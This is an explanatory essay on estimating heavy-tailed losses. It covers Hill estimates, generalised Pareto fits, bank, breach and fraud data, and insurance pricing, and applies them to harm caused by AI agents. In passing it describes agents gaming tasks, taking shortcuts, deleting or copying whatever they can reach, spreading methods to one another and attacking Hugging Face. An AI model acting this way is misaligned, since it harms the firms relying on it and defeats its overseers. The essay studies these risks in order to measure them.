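Suppose a firm has recorded ten gaming events, which caused losses of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 160 hours. A simple check for a heavy tail in such data is the *mean-excess plot*. An analyst averages the amounts by which losses above a threshold exceed it, then plots this average for a range of thresholds. Exponential losses give a flat line. Pareto losses with α above 1 give a rising straight line, because their average excess over a threshold v is v/(α − 1). At α = 1.5, for example, the average excess is 40 hours over a threshold of 20 and 80 hours over a threshold of 40.

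The *Hill estimator* gives a value for α. If the chance of a loss above x falls as x^(−α) beyond a threshold u, then for losses above u

P(ln(X/u) > s) = P(X > u·e^s) = exp(−αs).

The logarithm of X/u therefore has an exponential distribution with an average of 1/α. The estimator averages these logarithms over the recorded losses above u and takes the reciprocal. With u = 20, four of the firm's losses are above the threshold, at 1.5, 2, 3 and 8 times its size. Their logarithms are 0.41, 0.69, 1.10 and 2.08, which average 1.07, so the estimate of α is 1/1.07, or 0.94.

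| Threshold, hours | Losses above it | Mean excess, hours | Hill estimate of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 48 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 52 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 4 | 53 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 3 | 57 | 1.13 |
| 40 | 2 | 70 | 1.12 |

The average loss can look finite or infinite depending on the threshold, because the Hill estimate crosses 1 between thresholds of 20 and 30 hours. The mean excess hardly rises between thresholds of 5 and 30 hours, which looks more exponential than Pareto. Without the 160-hour event, it would fall from 27 hours at the lowest threshold to 20 at the highest and would give no sign of a heavy tail.

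Chen and Wang (2024) warn in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that the mean-excess plot doesn't work when α is 1 or less. The true mean excess is then infinite at every threshold, but the mean excess calculated from a record of losses is always finite and depends mostly on the largest loss so far.

The Hill estimate has a standard error of about α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. With four losses and an estimate of 0.94, the true α could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 1.9. Estimating an α near 1 to within 0.1 takes about 380 losses above the threshold. Chen and Wang suggest setting the threshold in the top 1% to 5% of losses, where the estimate stays roughly the same as the threshold moves. For the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, for example, the estimate levels off at about 0.85 around the top 5%. If 380 losses make up the top 5%, the whole record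 needs about 7,700 events. At the invented rate of 0.002 gaming events an hour, collecting that many would take nearly 4 million agent-hours.

A third method fits a *generalised Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here ξ is 1/α, so the average is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, and β sets the scale. The extra parameter lets the fit start at losses where the tail isn't yet a pure power law. A theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies the choice by showing that, for nearly all the distributions statisticians commonly use, the excesses over a threshold approach this shape as the threshold rises. The threshold needed for a good approximation depends on the distribution, which the analyst doesn't know.

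All these methods also assume that losses larger than any in the record follow the same pattern as the largest recorded ones. The agent with three sizes of event violates this assumption. If its record has no severe event, it contains only losses of 1 and 100, and no curve fitted to those would predict a loss of 100,000.

### Why a lognormal can pass for a Pareto

The lognormal and the Pareto with α = 1.5, both with an average loss of 3 hours, make a good test of the Hill estimator. The table gives the estimate each distribution would produce in a very large sample, and the range that would contain 95% of estimates from samples of 1,000 Pareto losses.

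| Threshold | Lognormal | Pareto | Range for 1,000 Pareto losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of losses | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Top 5% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.9 |
| Top 1% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

The lognormal has no true tail index, and the estimated index keeps rising as the threshold rises. But with 1,000 losses, the rise stays within the range that chance allows for a Pareto at every threshold. An analyst who used only the top 1% of losses would need a record of roughly 9,000 losses to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the two distributions. With fewer losses, a Pareto and a lognormal can both fit the same tail well, but their estimates for a disaster will differ by orders of magnitude.

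### What a record with no severe events can prove

If the chance of a severe event in one run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so this p is close to 3/n, which is the rule of thumb when no events have been observed.

Suppose an agent could cause a loss of a million hours and has completed 1,000 clean runs. The upper bound on the chance of that loss is 0.3% per run, so the upper bound on the expected harm from it is 3,000 hours per run. Lowering the bound on expected harm to 1 hour would take about 3 million clean runs. Limiting the agent's access so that it could lose at most 10,000 hours would lower the bound to 30 hours without more testing.

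The 3,000 is an upper limit, and the evidence is also consistent with an expected harm of zero. An analyst who initially treated every value of p as equally likely would now estimate it at about 1 in 1,000 on average, for an expected harm of about 1,000 hours. These answers differ widely because we can learn little about a rare, huge loss from a clean record.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and similar to the runs it is applied to. If the 1,000 runs were 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks, and whether the agent took the shortcut depended entirely on the task, the record would contain only 50 independent trials. The bound would rise to 5.8%, and the expected harm at that bound to 58,000 hours. If the clean runs each lasted an hour and the agent will now work for 100 hours, the original bound becomes 0.3 severe events per run, even at a constant event rate.

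### Bank losses

A bank's operational losses come from failed processes, staff mistakes and misconduct, broken systems and outside events such as a fire. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking rules, collected more than 47,000 of these losses from 89 banks in a 2002 survey. Moscadelli (2004) analysed them in *The Modelling of Operational Risk* and found that a generalised Pareto distribution was a good fit for the largest losses, those above a threshold. The shape parameter ξ was above 1 in six of the eight business lines, with a maximum of 1.39, so the fitted average loss in those six was infinite.

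Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk*, reproduce his figures for three of these lines. The ranges in the table use the standard approximation (1 + ξ)/√k for the error of ξ, where k is again the number of losses above the threshold.

| Business line | Losses | Above threshold | ξ | α | Approximate 95% range of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
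| Corporate finance | 423 | 42 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 0.54 to 1.9 |
| Trading and sales | 5,132 | 512 | 1.17 | 0.85 | 0.74 to 1.02 |
| Payment and settlement | 1,852 | 187 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.65 to 1.10 |

Cirillo and Taleb describe ξ as significantly above 1 for all three lines, while Chen and Wang count only two significant cases among all eight. Corporate finance is hard to accept as a significant case, because its estimate comes from 42 losses and is compatible with ξ well below 1, where the average is finite. Taken together, the records make it likely that α is close to 1, but they don't show whether it is above or below 1.

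In the trading data, about one loss in ten exceeds the threshold of €193,000. Above that threshold, under the fitted formula, a loss that is ten times rarer is about 15 times (10^1.17) as large. One loss in 100 exceeds €3.2 million and one in 1,000 exceeds €47 million. The record has only 5,132 losses, so estimates for losses rarer than about one in 5,000 are extrapolations. By the same formula, one loss in a million would exceed €150 billion, more than the €100 billion that Cirillo and Taleb assume a large international bank is worth.

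They use that value as the severity cap and apply their shadow-mean method. The worst 1% of trading losses then average €70 million. Moscadelli had used the median loss in that group, €8 million, because the average without a cap was infinite. Halving the cap to €50 billion lowers the average of the worst 1% of corporate finance losses from €191 million to €166 million. A rough estimate of the cap is therefore enough here, but the result still depends on the fitted ξ, which could change with a different threshold.

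Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, examine how such fits affect risk management. If the average loss is infinite, one loss can use up all the capital a bank has set aside, a problem that Cirillo and Taleb, following this paper, call "one loss causes ruin".

Other specialists doubt the fits. Embrechts, Furrer and Kaufmann argue in *Quantifying Regulatory Capital for Operational Risk* that operational losses are so irregular that they barely meet the assumptions of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind these methods. Embrechts's lecture slides, *Quantitative Modeling of Operational Risk*, contrast Moscadelli's results with those of Dutta and Perry, who concluded in 2006 that the theory failed and preferred a different family of curves, the g-and-h distribution. If losses follow that distribution, the generalised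 Pareto becomes accurate only at extremely high thresholds, where few losses remain for fitting it.

Moscadelli (2016), in *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test*, reported that the Basel Committee planned to stop letting banks set capital with their own models of operational risk, but to keep the collection of loss data as part of a standard method.

### Data breaches

Two studies of stolen and exposed personal records reached different conclusions about the tail. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, analysed 956 breaches between 2000 and 2008, mainly in the United States, measuring each by the number of people whose data it exposed. Above about 70,000 people, the sizes followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. If the 0.1 is a standard error, the estimate comes from about 50 breaches and its 95% range is about 0.5 to 0.9.

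They also found that a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential, fit significantly better below 70,000 but not above. They attribute the shortage of small breaches to missing reports, since millions of infected home computers must have leaked data that never reached the list.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (*Hype and heavy tails*, 2016) used a larger list of breaches made public between 2005 and 2015, of which 2,253 had a known size. They fitted more than 20 distributions to the whole range of sizes. A statistical test rejected all of them except the lognormal, which it did not reject (P = 0.21).

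The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because neither study found a pure power law over the whole range. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Edwards and colleagues used is also a weak check on the tail. It measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative curves, and with 2,253 breaches it rejects a curve at the 5% level only if that gap exceeds about 0.029. Errors in the probabilities of the largest 1% of breaches can't produce a gap above about 0.01, so the lognormal could be badly wrong about the 22 largest and still pass. Edwards and colleagues do note that the largest breaches depart from the fitted line.

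Their forecasts show how much the choice of curve matters. From September 2015, their model gave a 53.6% chance of a breach of at least 10 million records within a year and a 25.7% chance of one of at least 80 million within three years. A power law with α = 0.7 that matched the 53.6% figure would put the three-year chance at about 42%. The two curves are still fairly close at 80 million records, and they would move further apart for larger breaches.

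According to both studies, record losses alone are not evidence of a trend. Edwards and colleagues found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years and attribute the alarming headlines to heavy tails. Maillart and Sornette calculate that with α = 0.7, the total number of people affected grows roughly as time to the power of 1.4 even if the rate of breaches stays constant, because a longer record is more likely to include a giant breach.

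Maillart and Sornette also suggest that the tail comes largely from differences in the size of organisations and has little to do with attackers. When organisations were grouped by size, the largest breach in each group grew as the number of employees to the power of 1.3, so an organisation with ten times the staff could lose about 20 times as many records. The number of organisations with more than s employees falls roughly as 1/s. If a breach exposes a large part of what an organisation holds, a loss above x requires an organisation with more than about x^(1/1.3) employees, and the chance of that falls as x^(−0.77). This exponent is within the error of the 0.7 they measured. They infer that, once inside, intruders find it about as easy to take many records as a few.

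The same argument would apply to agents that delete or copy whatever they can reach. If reach grows in proportion to a company's size, losses across all companies would have an α of about 1, regardless of the agents' habits. Each company would still have a fixed cap on severity. A tail index estimated from a national list of incidents could therefore be right for an insurer of many firms but wrong for any single firm.

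### Fraud that grows while nobody notices

The closest human parallel to a gaming event is a person who hides losses or invents profits to look successful. Cirillo and Taleb mention two cases of fraudulent trading, which cost Société Générale $6 billion and Daiwa $1.4 billion. Two cases chosen for their size can't be used to estimate a tail index, but records of false company accounts contain enough cases to estimate one.

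*Fraud Power Laws* (Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou, 2024) reports a heavy tail in the sizes of detected misstatements, and Chen and Wang give the paper's estimate of α as 0.65. The paper explains the tail with a model in which a manager inflates earnings for personal gain without knowing how good the monitor is. Each time the monitor misses the fraud, the manager thinks less of the monitor and inflates earnings further, so the fraud grows steeply until someone detects it.

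This is close to the growth model in which α is the discovery rate divided by the growth rate. An α of 0.65 would mean that the growth rate of fraud is about 1.5 times its discovery rate. If discovery took a year on average, the fraud would double roughly every five months. Cheynel and colleagues add a reason why the growth rate might depend on the monitor. If so, a weak monitor would increase harm both by slowing discovery and by encouraging bolder fraud.

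Most corporate fraud probably never enters such a record. Dyck and colleagues estimate the chance of detection at about one in three, with a 95% range of 24% to 45%. If that chance is the same for frauds of every size, the record gives the right tail index but only about a third of the true event rate. But in a model where the largest frauds are those that escaped notice longest, the undetected frauds may well be larger than the detected ones.

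An agent with no memory of earlier runs can't learn from a monitor's failures in this way, but agents that share messages can, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Carrying these tails over to agents

Some of the mechanisms behind these records don't depend on who acts. A deleted database costs its owner the same whether an employee, an intruder or an agent deleted it, and a false figure spreads through reports no matter who entered it. Estimates of α are also similar across fields. Chen and Wang list 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and nuclear accidents and about 0.85 for wildfire costs. Cost overruns in information technology projects, which may be closer to an agent's ordinary work, can also have an α of 1 or less.

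These values agree partly because Chen and Wang were collecting examples of infinite-mean models. They note that ordinary financial returns usually have a finite mean. A survey of all kinds of loss would show a wider spread of values.

The unit is another problem, because breach studies count records and agents' owners care about money or hours. If cost grows as the number of records to the power of c, the tail index of cost is α/c, where α is the tail index of the record counts. With α = 0.7, the average cost is infinite if cost is proportional to records (c = 1), but finite if cost grows as their square root (c = 0.5), which gives a tail index of 1.4. Nobody is sure which assumption is closer to the truth. Edwards and colleagues applied two cost models to their forecast of breaches for the next three years and got totals of $4 billion and $179 billion.

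Agents also differ from bank staff in ways that could push the tail in either direction:

| Feature of agents | Effect on a tail taken from human losses |
|---|---|
| Permissions | A firm can set an agent's severity cap in advance, though a stray password may raise it |
| Speed | Damage grows faster, and the tail is heavier unless detection speeds up too |
| Copying | A method that one agent finds can spread to hundreds within hours, as it did at Hugging Face |
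| Shared model | Copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so losses arrive together |

The shared model is the most serious statistical difference, because tail estimates assume independent losses. If each flaw causes similar losses at ten firms, 380 losses above the threshold amount to only about 38 independent ones, and the error of the Hill estimate is about three times what the formula gives. Chen and Wang also warn that the estimator is sensitive to dependence.

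Agents are in one respect easier to study than dishonest managers, who leave gaps in the accounts. A company can log all of an agent's actions, so it could in principle find every gaming event in a sample of runs and measure the loss from each.

Neither the Cornell and Princeton experiments nor METR's catalogue contains the list of losses needed to estimate a tail. The Cornell study would have been large enough for a rough estimate if it had measured each behaviour in hours. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is calibrating their model of agent harm against data from actual use. The figures from banking and computer security are therefore a good reason to test a decision against an α below 1, but not to adopt any particular value.

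### Forecasting rare behaviour

Extreme value methods can also help estimate the frequency of a severe shortcut that has never happened. For a short, specific action, an evaluator can often calculate the probability that a language model produces it without waiting for it to occur. These probabilities vary across tasks, and their distribution also has a tail.

Suppose an evaluator calculates the chance that an agent runs a particular destructive command on each of 1,000 test tasks. The largest chance is 1 in 10,000, and the largest few chances follow a power law with an index of 1. Among 100,000 tasks in real use, the largest chance would typically be about 100 times higher, or 1 in 100. A firm would then know that some of its tasks are dangerous, even though the command never appeared in testing.

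A forecast of this kind is reliable only to the extent that the test tasks resemble real ones, and it becomes unreliable when extrapolation pushes a probability towards 1. It is also hard to apply to long runs, where an agent can cause the same harm through thousands of different sequences of steps. It covers only how often the command appears, so the damage the command would do needs a separate estimate.

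### Pricing insurance for agents

An insurer that covers agents has to set a price even though the tail is uncertain. The expected payment for one event is the average severity, with each loss capped at the policy limit. For Pareto losses with a minimum of 1 and α below 1, the expected payment under a limit of H is 1 + (H^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α). The table applies this formula to the range of α that Maillart and Sornette report for breaches.

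| Tail index α | Expected payment, limit of 1,000,000 | Expected payment, limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 627 | 98 |
| 0.7 | 208 | 51 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 28 |

An error of 0.1 either way in α changes the fair price about eightfold with the high limit and three- to fourfold with the low limit. A lower limit therefore makes the cover easier to price as well as cheaper, but it leaves the largest losses with the customer.

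Insurers usually deal with uncertainty by pooling many customers, which fails when the average loss is infinite. Suppose 100 firms each have one loss and share the total equally. A firm's share exceeds a large amount x if the total exceeds 100x, and by the single-big-jump formula the chance of that is about 100 · P(X > 100x). For Pareto losses this equals 100^(1−α) times the chance that the firm's own loss exceeds x. Sharing therefore makes a large bill ten times less likely when α = 1.5, but about four times more likely when α = 0.7. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, prove more generally that anyone who minimises risk by a sensible measure would rather keep one infinite-mean Pareto loss than hold a diversified mixture of them.

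A policy limit restores the benefit of pooling, because every payment then has a finite average, but the pool may have to be very large. With α = 0.7 and a limit of 1,000,000, an insurer needs about 224,000 independent claims before the standard deviation of the total falls to 10% of its average. With a limit of 10,000, it needs about 9,500 claims.

Claims from agents are unlikely to be independent. Nagaraj and Lee show that when many agents run on one model, a common fault sets a minimum expected shortfall that adding agents doesn't reduce. An insurer could limit its total payout for any single fault in a model, but it would have to decide in advance how to tell one fault from several, the same counting problem that California's lawyers face.
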